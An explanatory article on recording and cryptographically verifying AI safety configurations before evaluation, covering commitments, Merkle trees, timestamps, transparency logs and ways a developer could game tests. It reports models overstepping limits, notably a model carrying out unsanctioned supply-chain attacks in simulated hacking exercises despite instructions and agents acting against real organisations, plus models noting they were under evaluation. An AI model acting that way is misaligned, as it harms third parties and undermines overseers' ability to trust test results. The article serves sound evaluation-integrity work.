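# Recording and Verifying AI Safety Configurations Before Evaluation

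## Declared settings, recorded settings and settings actually run

Recording a safety configuration before evaluation means writing down the settings under which an AI model will be tested and lodging the dated document with someone other than the developer. Verifying it means checking afterwards that nobody changed the document and that the test ran under those settings. The practice borrows from clinical trials, where researchers register a plan before they collect data, and from computer security, which has methods for showing that a file has not changed and for checking what software a machine has loaded. It is needed because the same model can refuse a request in one set-up and carry it out in another, and a published score rarely comes with enough detail to tell which set-up produced it.

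### What there is to declare

A *safety configuration* is the full set of settings that determine how a model behaves under test or in use. It includes the weights, which are the numbers that training produced; changing them makes a different model. The system prompt is the standing text that the developer places ahead of every conversation. Sampling settings, such as temperature, control how random the choice of each next word is. Safety classifiers are separate programs that score requests and answers and block the ones above a threshold. Monitors follow what the model does over a session and can alert a person or stop the work. The configuration also includes the tools the model may use, such as a browser or a command line, and the networks it can reach.

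An *evaluation protocol* covers the tasks, how hard testers try to draw out a capability, the scoring rule, the runs they exclude, and the result that counts as a pass. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in October 2024, lists the usual ways of drawing out a capability. Testers rewrite prompts, tune settings such as temperature, train the model further, break its safeguards, or build software around it that lets it browse and manage files. Any of these can raise a score. AISI also said it eventually wanted to define in advance which results would count as crossing a danger threshold.

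Changing one setting can change a result substantially. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the GPT-6 Astra model, reports how often models produced unwanted outcomes in realistic workplace applications. OpenAI tested the models with and without a "confirmation policy", a text that tells the model when to stop and ask the user. With the policy, the rate fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Sol's rate was therefore about five and a half times Astra's without the policy and less than three times Astra's with it.

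Scoring rules matter just as much. The same card reports 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how behind biological threats, with a warning line at 80%, the expert baseline. Astra scored 63.33% but refused many of the questions. Under a more cautious rule, which counts every refusal as a success, it scored 90.00%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, excludes refused questions from its own scores. That rule would give Astra about 86%, assuming that refusals earned nothing in the raw score. To its credit, OpenAI published both of its figures and had used the cautious rule in earlier cards. But the same answers can fall above or below the warning line depending on the scoring rule, so a reader would want to know that the rule was chosen before anyone saw the answers.

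Most published results don't allow even this much checking. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, searched about 100,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks for a few basic settings, including temperature, token limit and prompt template. At least one was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Several organisations rarely reported the same metric, but when they did, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of groups. Differences in settings probably explain part of this, but nobody can tell how much when the settings are missing. The cards collect what evaluators publish after a run, and the paper leaves commitments made beforehand to preregistration systems.

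### GPT-6 Astra without its classifiers

In September 2026 AISI announced that, in simulations, Astra "conducts unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more frequently than previous OpenAI models". A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. AISI had given Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident, while other AI models simulated the internet's responses. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

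AISI ran these tests without the model's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block this activity. The public product has more safeguards. OpenAI describes its cyber protection as layered: refusals learned in training, system-level classifiers, and detection and disruption of misuse after it occurs. AISI noted that OpenAI intends its standard safeguards to stop the behaviour.

The 29.2% figure is roughly how often the model completes an attack in this simulation when one protective layer, the classifiers, is removed and an automated reply tells the model to use its best judgement each time it asks for permission. It is not the rate for an ordinary customer, so reporting it without these settings is misleading. The test is still fair. A determined attacker may get past the classifiers, so an evaluator who wants to know how the model behaves without them has to remove them. OpenAI runs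 many of its own safety benchmarks without system-level safeguards for much the same reason.

The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. According to OpenAI's card, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 samples in AISI's evaluation when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. These counts differ from the percentages in AISI's later post.

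A similar question came up in December 2026, after Astra and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* pointed out that the tested models lacked guardrails that the public versions have. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model came with stricter safeguards. That may well be right, but an outside reader has to take it on trust.

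### Four parties and their doubts

The *developer* makes the model and chooses its configuration. The *evaluator* runs the test. The *record holder* receives, dates and keeps the declaration. The *reader* is whoever relies on the result, such as a regulator, customer, insurer or member of the public.

Readers have reason to doubt developers, because a company with a launch date may be tempted to choose its exclusions or pass mark after seeing the scores and then claim that was always the plan. Evaluators share that doubt, and those who reach the model through the developer's own servers also cannot see which weights or classifiers are in use. Developers also control how much time evaluators get. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio agreed on five business days with Astra and got four, although a standard that several evaluators have adopted describes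 20 or more as often necessary.

Developers worry that their weights could be stolen and that revealing a classifier's exact threshold would help people evade it. OpenAI keeps parts of its internal safeguards report private because attackers could use them. Developers also bear the consequences of an evaluator's design choices. AISI disclosed that in 10 of the 122 runs of a hacking exercise in 2026, agents built on models from two companies took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The agents had live internet access, and classifiers were disabled. OpenAI points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the open internet. In a statement quoted by CyberScoop, AISI said the exercise used "conditions that do not reflect how frontier models are made available to the public". Without an agreed record of the settings, readers can judge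 such a dispute only by deciding whose account to believe.

Evaluators keep their tasks from developers, who could train models on them. Readers may also distrust evaluators. METR, an evaluation nonprofit, has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. A record holder could also backdate an entry for a friend, lose an entry or leak one.

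### A declaration with eight items

An outside evaluator is going to test whether Tarn-3, a model from a fictional developer called Tarn, will carry out cyberattacks. On 1 March, a week before the test, Tarn sends a registry the following declaration. The right-hand column gives one way the test could quietly depart from each item, and is not part of the declaration.

| Item | What Tarn declares | A departure that would matter |
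|---|---|---|
| Weights | The final Tarn-3 files | An earlier version that refuses more often |
| System prompt | The 900-word text that customers' sessions use | An extra line telling the model to decline security questions |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0; up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer | A limit of 4,000 tokens, which cuts hard tasks short |
| Classifier version and threshold | Cyber classifier 4.2, blocking at a score of 0.80 or above | A threshold of 0.60 during the test, so that more gets blocked |
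| Monitor coverage | Every session in which the model uses tools | One session in ten |
| Tools | Command line and Python, no browser | A working browser |
| Network access | The test network only | A route to the open internet |
| Evaluation protocol | 200 tasks, five attempts each; a refusal counts as safe; Tarn-3 passes with fewer than 20 completed attacks in 1,000 attempts | Dropping 50 tasks after seeing the results |

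The safety configuration includes every setting, down to network access. Some departures from the declared settings make the model look better and others make it look worse, and several could happen by accident.

### Hashes and signatures

Two tools from cryptography make it possible to check such a document. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a standard procedure computes from a file of any size, from a page of text to many gigabytes of weights. The widely used SHA-256 procedure always produces 64 characters, and the same file always gives the same hash. Changing 0.80 to 0.81 in Tarn's declaration gives a hash with no visible relation to the old one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Tarn can therefore hand over the hash in March and the document in June, and anyone can recompute the hash to check whether the document is the same.

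A bare hash doesn't keep a file secret if the file has few possible contents. For example, if the file contains only a threshold between 0.00 and 1.00 in hundredths, an outsider can hash all 101 possibilities and find the match. A commitment prevents this by mixing in a secret random value.

To create a *digital signature*, software combines a file's hash with a private key that the signer keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key, which the signer publishes, can check that this private key signed exactly this file. A valid signature on the declaration therefore shows that whoever held Tarn's key signed it, but the contents could still be false. The signature also doesn't prove when the declaration was signed. The signer can type any date into the document, so a dated record needs someone other than the signer.

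### Three meanings of "attestation"

The word *attestation* has three meanings in this field, and a phrase like "an attested configuration" can carry any of them.

In accounting, an attestation is a signed opinion that an auditor gives after examining evidence, such as an opinion that Tarn followed its own testing procedure. The opinion's reliability depends on the auditor's competence, independence and access.

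In software engineering, an attestation is a small, signed, machine-readable file that records, for instance, that the program with a certain hash was built from certain source code. A build system can produce one automatically, without human judgement.

In hardware security, *remote attestation* means that a processor uses a built-in key to sign a hash, called a measurement, of the software it loaded into a protected area of memory. An auditor's opinion may rest on this kind of evidence, but an accurate hash does not show that the software, such as a classifier, is well designed.

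### Four claims

Suppose the test is over and Tarn announces a pass, with 12 completed attacks in 1,000 attempts. Anyone who wants to rely on that result needs four separate claims to hold:

1. Existence: the declaration existed by 1 March.
2. Integrity: nobody has changed it since.
3. Execution: the declared settings were in force while the test ran.
4. Adequacy: those settings were good enough for safety.

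Evidence for one claim does not establish the next. An email from the registry on 1 March acknowledging "Tarn-3 declaration, two pages" is decent evidence that the declaration existed by then. It doesn't help show that the two pages Tarn publishes in June are the same ones, unless it also contains their hash.

The gap between integrity and execution is wider. A perfectly preserved document can specify a threshold of 0.80 while the test server runs at 0.60 because an engineer left it there, without any dishonesty. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router in AISI's December test let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so they started from a better position than AISI had intended. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, 19 days after publishing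 its system card, because the earlier runs were misconfigured. A hash of the intended settings lodged before either test would still have matched afterwards. Catching errors like these requires execution evidence, such as logs from the run, an observer in the room, or remote attestation.

Proving which settings were run does not show that the safeguards or the evaluation were adequate. Tarn could declare a weak classifier, run exactly that classifier, and prove it conclusively. The pass mark might be too lenient or the tasks too easy, or the model might behave better because it recognises a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra's reasoning included remarks about being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting and 50.6% at another. Partly for that reason, and partly because it had only three days, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour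 it saw substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe. In 2026, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, told NPR that it remains very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the specific settings of the test.

Even a sound judgement of adequacy applies only to the configuration the evaluator tested. If Tarn raises the threshold for its customers to 0.95 in July, the classifier will block less. The March record will still be genuine, but the test result will no longer describe the product.

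## Commitments, timestamps and public logs

Tarn can't publish its whole declaration in March without giving away the classifier's exact threshold. But if it waits until June, nobody has reason to believe the document hasn't changed since March. Cryptography lets Tarn publish something in March that fixes the document's contents without revealing them, while outsiders supply the date.

### Commitments

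Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, give the standard definition of a *commitment scheme*. It is an algorithm that takes a message m and a fresh random value r and returns a short value:

com = Commit(m; r)

Tarn publishes com in March. In June it opens the commitment by revealing m and r, and anyone can rerun the algorithm to check that it produces com. The scheme must be *hiding*, which means that com reveals nothing about m, and *binding*, which means that nobody can feasibly open the same com to two different messages.

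A bare hash is binding, but it doesn't hide a single threshold, and adding a few more fields doesn't help much. Suppose the secret part of a declaration has four fields, such as a temperature, a blocking threshold, the percentage of sessions monitored and a pass mark, each with 100 plausible values. That makes 100⁴, or 10⁸, possible files. At a modest million hashes a second, a laptop can try them all and find the matching file within 100 seconds.

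The remedy is to hash a random value together with the file: com = SHA-256(r ‖ m), where ‖ means "joined end to end" and r is 256 random bits. The guesser would then have to try about 10⁸⁵ combinations, which is too many to search. Programmers call this a salted hash. Password systems often store the salt openly, but here r has to stay secret until the commitment is opened, or the 100-second attack works again.

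Two details are easy to get wrong: r needs a fixed length, and Tarn must keep it safe. If r could be any length, Tarn could later claim that its last character was really the first character of the file, and the same com would open to two slightly different files. Without r, nobody can open the commitment, and an outsider cannot tell whether Tarn has lost it or is pretending.

### A fixed format

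A hash depends on a file's exact bytes, not their meaning. The hashes will differ if one program writes the threshold as 0.80 and another as 0.8, or if an editor changes the line endings or reorders the fields, so re-saving a file can look like tampering even when no setting has changed.

The opposite failure, in which programs read different declarations from identical bytes, is worse. YAML, a common format for settings files, is meant to have each field only once, but programs differ in how strictly they enforce this. Suppose Tarn's file lists the threshold twice, first as 0.80 and then as 0.60. Some programs might keep the first value and others the last, so Tarn could still choose its threshold in June even though the commitment was binding. To prevent this, everyone has to agree beforehand on a single *canonical* format, with one field order, one way to write numbers and one text encoding,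 and software has to reject any file that breaks the rules.

PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest) is a small open format for recording evaluation claims before a run. *I implemented PRML in two languages* describes fixing a metric, a comparison, a threshold, the dataset's hash, a random seed and the producer's name in advance. These fields cover part of an evaluation protocol but very little of a safety configuration, since none of them would hold a system prompt or a monitor's coverage. The author wrote a second implementation from the written specification alone to test whether it would produce the same bytes as the first, and it did on all 12 test files.

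That is a reasonable test, but the same person wrote both programs and the specification. *Independent cryptographic review of PRML*, a later appeal for funds, sought money to pay outsiders to find out whether two implementations can still produce different bytes for the same criteria, and whether one sealed commitment can open to different criteria. The second would violate the binding property.

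### Opening one item out of eight

If Tarn makes a single commitment to the whole declaration, it has to reveal all of it or none of it. It may well want to show the public its pass mark but show the classifier threshold only to an auditor. A *Merkle tree*, which combines hashes in pairs until only one remains, makes this possible.

Tarn numbers its eight items in the order of the declaration, from the weights (1) to the evaluation protocol (8). It hashes each one with its own random value, giving the leaf hashes L1 to L8. Then it hashes neighbouring leaves together, hashes those results together, and so on up to the root:

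```
                     root
               /              \
           N1-4                N5-8
         /      \            /      \
      N1-2      N3-4      N5-6      N7-8
      /  \      /  \      /  \      /  \
     L1  L2    L3  L4    L5  L6    L7  L8
```

In March Tarn lodges only the root, which is 32 bytes long. To open item 8 in June it publishes the text of the evaluation protocol, the random value r8 and three hashes: L7, N5-6 and N1-4. A reader then works upwards:

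1. Hash r8 and the protocol text to get L8.
2. Hash L7 with L8 to get N7-8.
3. Hash N5-6 with N7-8 to get N5-8.
4. Hash N1-4 with N5-8 and compare the result with the root from March.

If they match, this protocol was item 8 of the March declaration, and the reader has learned nothing about the threshold in item 4. Each leaf needs its own random value because some items are easy to guess. Item 7, for example, records only that the model can reach the test network, and it has few plausible alternatives. If Tarn had used the same value for every leaf, opening item 8 would reveal that value, and a reader who holds L7 could quickly guess item 7 and check the guess against it.

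A careful design also adds different marker bytes to the start of leaves and higher nodes before hashing them. Otherwise someone could pass off the combined 64 bytes of L7 and L8 as the text of a single item.

Opening items separately can mislead readers. Item 8, "fewer than 20 completed attacks in 1,000 attempts", sounds strict, but a member of the public who sees only that item can't know that item 3 cut every answer off at 4,000 tokens, which makes the limit easier to meet. An auditor who sees all eight items can catch this.

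### Timestamps

A commitment does not show when it was made. The cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed the basic remedy in 1991, in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*. A customer sends a service the hash of a document, so the service never sees the contents. The service adds the time and signs the result. Since a dishonest service could sign a false time, each new certificate also includes part of the previous customers' requests. To insert a backdated certificate, the service would have to change certificates that other customers already hold.

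Timestamping today commonly follows a simpler scheme, RFC 3161, in which a timestamping authority signs the hash together with the time from its clock. Anyone can check the signature, but they have to trust that the clock is right, and anyone who steals the authority's key can sign a hash with any date.

OpenTimestamps relies on the Bitcoin blockchain instead. It gathers many users' hashes into a Merkle tree and places the root in a Bitcoin transaction. Rewriting an old block would take an enormous amount of computing, so users don't have to trust a single company. The dates are approximate because a block's recorded time can be off by an hour or more. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) used OpenTimestamps to timestamp the plan for each step of a study of what language models learned from faulty texts. Gracia claims only that each file existed by the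 time its block was made.

A stamp of 1 March shows only that Tarn's declaration existed by that date, and Tarn may have written it in January. The stamp also doesn't show that the declaration came before the test, unless somebody other than Tarn can say when the test began. In three of Gracia's steps, the block came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so the evidence for the order of events in those steps comes from the study's own logs.

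To show that a file is no *older* than some date, its creator can include something that nobody could have known earlier, as kidnappers do when they photograph a hostage with the day's newspaper. Tarn could copy the hash of the newest Bitcoin block into its declaration on 28 February. Nobody could have predicted that hash, so the file must have been finished after the block was created, and the 1 March timestamp shows that it existed by then.

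A fresh number dates only the assembled file, since Tarn could paste it into an old text. The method is stronger when the number affects what follows. If the evaluator issues a random number on 8 March and uses it to pick the 200 tasks, nobody can have prepared answers in February for that particular selection.

### Public logs

A timestamp in Tarn's own files is useful only if Tarn discloses it. A *transparency log* is a public list that its operator can add entries to, but nobody can remove an entry without leaving evidence. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which is used to protect websites. A browser trusts a site because a company called a certification authority has vouched for it in a file called a certificate, but authorities sometimes issue certificates to the wrong people. Certificate Transparency requires authorities to enter certificates in public logs, where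 domain owners can look for ones they never ordered.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) is an experimental specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. The log it describes is one large Merkle tree with entries as leaves, and two kinds of proof keep the log's operator honest. The editors, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, remark that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

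An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the log. It works the same way as the opening of item 8. Each additional hash doubles the number of entries the proof can cover, so a log of eight entries needs three hashes and a log of a million needs 20 (2²⁰ is slightly more than a million). Twenty hashes take up 640 bytes.

A *consistency proof* shows that today's log still contains yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose a reader saved the root when the log had four entries, and the log now has seven. The operator sends one hash, which covers entries five to seven. The reader hashes the saved root together with this hash and compares the result with today's root. If someone had altered any of the first four entries, the two would not match. Other sizes need a few more hashes (going from three entries to seven takes four), but a log of a million entries never needs more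 than 21.

Neither proof prevents bad entries. The system works because domain owners have a strong interest in finding them and keep checking the log. A log of AI declarations would need people with a similar interest, perhaps regulators, rival developers or journalists. If the entries are hiding commitments, these people can see only that Tarn lodged something, so each entry also needs a plain-text label with the developer, the model and the evaluation.

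The IETF has since generalised the idea to signed statements about any product, under the name Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues), a proposed standard since June 2026, describes a service that checks a signed statement against its admission rules, adds it to a log and returns a *receipt*. The receipt contains an inclusion proof, and anyone can check it without contacting the service. The service does not need to interpret the statement, which may be encrypted, so it could log Tarn's commitment.

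SCITT is still unfinished. In late November 2026, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed the companion specification, which covers how programs submit statements and fetch receipts, as being with the editors, and one receipt format as due for review on 17 December. The page also listed 39 related documents, many about recording what AI agents do. One of these, a 13-page draft from September, proposes using SCITT to register evaluation criteria before a run. Anyone may submit such a draft, so being listed doesn't mean the IETF endorses it.

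### One log with two versions

A log operator can cheat without altering any entries by keeping two versions of the log. For example, the regulator could see a version in which Tarn's March entry declares a threshold of 0.80, while customers see one in which the same entry declares 0.95. Each version has its own root, and all its inclusion and consistency proofs check out. Laurie and colleagues say that an operator can get around their auditing in this way, that readers therefore have to treat the log as a trusted third party, and that the remedies are outside the scope of their document.

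Readers could catch the fraud by comparing roots with each other, but few would bother. Later log designs use *witnesses*, independent organisations that each remember the last root they saw. When the operator publishes a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof between the two and signs the new root only if the proof is valid. A witness needs very little storage and never has to read the entries. Readers ignore any root that has too few witness signatures.

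The number of signatures readers require determines how many witnesses must be corrupt for a fraud to succeed. If there are five witnesses and readers require four signatures, an operator who presents two versions of the log needs eight signatures in all, so at least three witnesses must sign both versions. Honest witnesses never do that, so the fraud needs at least three corrupt ones. If readers require only three signatures, one corrupt witness is enough. If they require two, the operator needs no corrupt witnesses, because it can show each version to a different pair.

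The arithmetic assumes that the witnesses are independent. Five servers owned by Tarn's cloud provider would count as one. Witnesses also don't check whether an entry is true, so a false declaration can still get their signatures.

### Use in AI evaluation

AI evaluations currently use very few of these techniques. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) proposes a common format for testing AI agents, but its reports are still unsigned, so anyone who handles them could edit them. The protocol's planned additions include hashes of the test specification and sealed commitments to the expected answers. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a procedure for people to follow when preregistering and reporting AI evaluations.

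PRML is the most developed technically. According to its author's funding appeal, *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, nine fields are written to a canonical file, and the file's hash gets an RFC 3161 timestamp. The hash can also be entered in Rekor, a public log for software signatures. A checking program later returns PASS, FAIL or TAMPERED. The author also read all 29 published case studies from a Singapore government programme that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds, and found that a reader could recover the decision rule in only three. That count is one person's reading, and the author has a product to promote, but the case studies are public, so anyone can repeat it.

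The appeal reports that adoption is close to zero and no paid pilot has closed. The best objection its author has heard came from an assurance firm whose assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. If a reader trusts that firm, a dated plan in its files serves the same purpose as a commitment in a log. The cryptography becomes worthwhile when readers don't trust the firm, have never heard of it, or need to check the record ten years later, when the firm may no longer exist.

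Who maintains the record also matters. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) designs a system for public agencies that use a language model to help score funding applications. The agency signs a list of hashes for the approved model, scoring rubric, prompt template and software, and stores it in a transparency log when it adopts the policy, so that it can't quietly change the approved configuration afterwards. Bicakci concedes that an agency has a conflict of interest if it maintains its own list, and would prefer an independent body to maintain it.

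### Twenty-seven declarations

A developer can follow every rule so far and still mislead by recording many declarations and revealing only the one that turned out well. *What writing the same spec in four languages taught me about YAML*, by PRML's author, describes this problem and explains that the format itself can't fix it, because the cryptographic checks can pass without achieving their purpose of showing that the developer committed before it knew the result.

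Suppose that Tarn-3 completes, on average, about 2.8% of the attacks it attempts. It should fail the test, because passing requires fewer than 20 completed attacks in 1,000 attempts. But results vary between tests, and if the attempts are independent, a model with this rate will still pass about 5% of the time, a risk readers can accept.

Now Tarn lodges 27 commitments, each to a protocol with a different random draw of 200 tasks. It runs all 27 tests privately and opens the commitment for one that passed. Each test has a 0.95 chance of failing, so the chance that all 27 fail is 0.95²⁷, or about 0.25. Tarn therefore has about a 75% chance of getting at least one pass that it can show.

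| Declarations lodged | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.23 |
| 14 | 0.51 |
| 27 | 0.75 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

A reader who examines the revealed declaration will find nothing wrong with it. The commitment opens correctly, the timestamp is earlier than the run, the inclusion proof is valid, and the protocol is sensible.

The 75% figure assumes that the 27 protocols pass or fail independently. If they were just different ways to score the same answers, they would tend to pass or fail together and the chance would be lower, down to 5% if they always agreed. Protocols that use new tasks and fresh runs come much closer to independence. Twenty-seven is a realistic number, since three scoring rules, three token limits and three lists of excluded tasks give 27 combinations.

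Tarn would not need luck if it lodged several documents, each with a different pass mark (fewer than 20, fewer than 30, fewer than 40 and so on), and revealed the one with the strictest mark it met. It would then pass almost every time. But readers could see a lax pass mark in the revealed document and object to it.

### Slots, counts and a duty to reveal

PRML's author names three possible remedies: publishing the declaration before the run, having an outside registrar number the declarations in sequence, and anchoring each one with an outside service such as a preregistration site or a blockchain. The next version of PRML is to require anchoring from producers in its high-risk tier. Anchoring alone doesn't help much, because Tarn can anchor all 27 declarations with accurate dates, and somebody still has to notice that there are 27.

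One approach is to allow a single slot per evaluation. The evaluator, not Tarn, opens a slot called "Tarn-3, cyberattack test, March" at the registry, which accepts one declaration for it. Later changes appear as dated amendments. The chance of a lucky pass drops back to 5%, as long as there is only one slot. But Tarn could ask for a second slot called "Tarn-3 preview", or go to 27 evaluators and open one slot with each. So the rule works best when whoever relies on the result, such as a regulator or a large customer, names the registry and the slot beforehand and ignores all others.

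A registrar can also let developers file as many declarations as they like and number them. The reader then sees that the successful one was the 14th of 27 and can ask for a stricter result. The usual correction divides the acceptable risk by the number of tries, which gives 0.05 ÷ 27, or about 0.002, for each. This keeps the total risk at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. For the 2.8% model, it would lower the pass mark from fewer than 20 completed attacks to fewer than 14. The 12 that Tarn announced would still pass, so an honest developer with a good model can meet the stricter mark even when every declaration is counted.

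*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes a stricter form of this in its protocol for auditing claims that AI research agents have made discoveries. The protocol fixes a total error budget in advance, and every confirmatory audit that starts uses up part of it, even if nobody finishes the audit. Otherwise, a developer could stop a run that was going badly and call it a technical fault.

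Counting a developer's declarations depends on how they are labelled. In SCITT, each statement can carry a *subject*, an identifier that groups statements about the same thing, and Birkholz and colleagues suggest that readers use it to check that they have the complete set. But the issuer defines the subject, so a developer could hide 26 of its declarations by filing them under other names or in other logs. The registrar should therefore assign the subject and find out who is responsible for each submission. This is clerical work that no proof can replace.

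The third remedy is to require Tarn to open, by a fixed date such as 30 June, every commitment it lodged for Tarn-3. This can't be enforced mathematically, because Tarn can always claim to have lost r. The rule therefore has to count an unopened commitment as a failed test, or require Tarn to leave a sealed copy of each file and its r with the record holder on the day it commits. Tarn may fairly object that a full opening would expose its classifier threshold. The Merkle tree removes most of this problem, since Tarn can open item 8 of each declaration to the public and show item 4 only to an auditor.

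I expect these measures to work better together than alone: the evaluator opens the slot, the registrar assigns the numbers, and anything that stays closed counts as a failure by default. None of them covers a test that Tarn ran privately and never recorded. A lucky result in such a test helps Tarn little if the evaluator then runs the declared protocol once on fresh tasks, because the 2.8% model faces the same 5% chance as before. The more useful thing Tarn gets from private tests is information. It may have learned which scoring rule or token limit suits the model, and it can declare that one, once, with a perfect record.

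### The same record for a different run

Suppose Tarn did none of this. It lodged one declaration on 1 March with a threshold of 0.80, five witnesses signed the log's root, and in June Tarn opened all eight items. These records don't show whether the test server ran the classifier on 8 March at 0.80 or at the 0.60 an engineer had left there.

The commitment, timestamp, inclusion proof and signatures are byte-for-byte identical in both cases because all were complete a week before the server started. Even an expert could not tell the two cases apart by examining them.

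Filing more records after the test doesn't change this much. Inspect, AISI's open-source software for running evaluations, writes a log of each run, and *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs* describes an add-on that checks this log against the criteria hashed beforehand. This can catch an honest mistake, but whoever runs the test also controls the computer that writes the log and can edit the file before anyone hashes it. PRML's author calls the link between a commitment and evidence from the run the main remaining technical gap, and budgets more for it than for any other piece of work. A public log lists only the expected values, so evidence that the machine used them has to come from the machine. Bicakci's design fills the gap with a signed report from the processor about the software it loaded, which someone then compares with the list in the public log.

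## Fixing the model before the test, and proving the computation

Cryptography can also provide some evidence about the run itself. Tarn could attach to each answer a mathematical proof that the committed model produced it, and the evaluator could check the proof without seeing the weights. Researchers can now produce such proofs for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but the process is slow and covers only part of a safety configuration. Even a perfect proof would be of little use if Tarn had seen the test before committing to the model.

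### Valid proofs and misleading certificates

Luck and colleagues studied schemes in which a company proves to an auditor that a secret model is accurate, fair or private. In a typical scheme, the auditor reveals a test set, and the company commits to its model and then proves that the committed model scores well enough on it. The commitment stops the company from swapping the model later, but the company could already have built the model to suit the test set.

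In one experiment, a model was over 99% accurate on the audit set and under 30% accurate on fresh samples from the same distribution. In a fairness audit, the gap between a model's treatment of two groups was close to zero on the auditor's data and close to the maximum on other data. Rechecking the proofs wouldn't reveal such an attack, because the company follows every cryptographic step correctly. Standard statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data often found nothing wrong either. The attack still worked when the company knew only a small part of the test set.

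These figures don't carry over directly to language models. The main experiments used decision trees, simple models that sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the results for neural networks are preliminary. Still, the milder version of the problem affects public benchmarks, whose questions often end up in training data.

Luck and colleagues then examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six are vulnerable as described. The papers on the other three don't specify when the company sees the test set, but they mention public datasets, which a company could study beforehand. The proofs still correctly establish a fact about one dataset, so these findings don't mean the cryptography is broken. But readers want to know how the model will perform on later cases.

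### From one dataset to a distribution

Let h be the model and S the test set, drawn from a distribution D. Let f(h, S) = 1 mean that the model passes on S, and let F(h) = 1 mean that it has the property across all of D. The vulnerable schemes prove that f(h, S) = 1, but the auditor wants proof that F(h) = 1. When the property is accuracy, F(h) = 1 if the model's error rate on D is at most some limit t.

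Luck and colleagues define a secure scheme by four requirements:

- Completeness: a company whose model has the property passes, except with a small probability.
- Binding: the company can't change the model after committing to it.
- Zero knowledge: the auditor learns nothing about the model except that it has the property.
- Relaxed soundness: if the model lacks even a slightly weaker version of the property, it fails with high probability, however the company cheats.

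Only the fourth requirement is new. It refers to a weaker version because a test of any fixed size can't reliably distinguish a model just within the limit from one just over it.

Their protocol template, *commit-sample-prove*, meets all four. The company first commits to its model. The auditor then draws a test set from D and sends it to the company, which proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes. The test set is independent of the model and its training data because the auditor draws it after the commitment. Luck and colleagues prove that the risk of a wrong verdict is then about the same as the statistical risk of an unlucky sample. The template works with any standard commitment and proof system.

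To test accuracy, the auditor allows a margin δ and passes the model if its error rate on n test questions is at most t + δ. A model with a true error rate of at most t then wrongly fails with probability at most 2e^(−2nδ²). The same bound applies to the probability that a model with a true error rate above t + 2δ wrongly passes. With t = 5%, δ = 2% and 10,000 questions, each probability is at most 2e⁻⁸, or about 0.0007. Halving the margin while keeping the same bound requires four times as many questions.

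The formula assumes independent samples, but Tarn's 1,000 attempts are five attempts at each of 200 tasks. If the five attempts at a task always turned out the same way, the test would amount to 200 samples. A model that completes 2.8% of its attacks would then pass about 19% of the time, compared with 5% if all the attempts were independent. The real pass rate is probably between the two. Using 1,000 different tasks once each would avoid the problem but would require writing more tasks.

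### A safe order of steps

For Tarn-3, a safe order would look like this:

1. The evaluator fixes the protocol, including the kind of task, the number of tasks, the scoring rule and the pass mark.
2. Tarn finishes training and commits to the weights and every other setting.
3. The record holder dates the commitment and confirms to the evaluator that it has arrived.
4. The evaluator draws or writes the tasks, which nobody at Tarn has seen.
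5. Tarn runs the committed model on them, using random seeds that it didn't choose, and proves that each answer came from that model.
6. Tarn commits to the answers before anyone scores them.
7. The evaluator scores every answer under the original rule and retires the tasks.

If Tarn finds a bug after step 4, it can fix the bug and make a new commitment, but the evaluator then needs new tasks.

The protocol in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* has a version of step 6. It fixes the research agent's result, the baseline and the control results before final scoring. In a formal audit, an independent authority would hold the sealed test. So far the protocol's designers have run the audits themselves, and no authority has issued a certificate.

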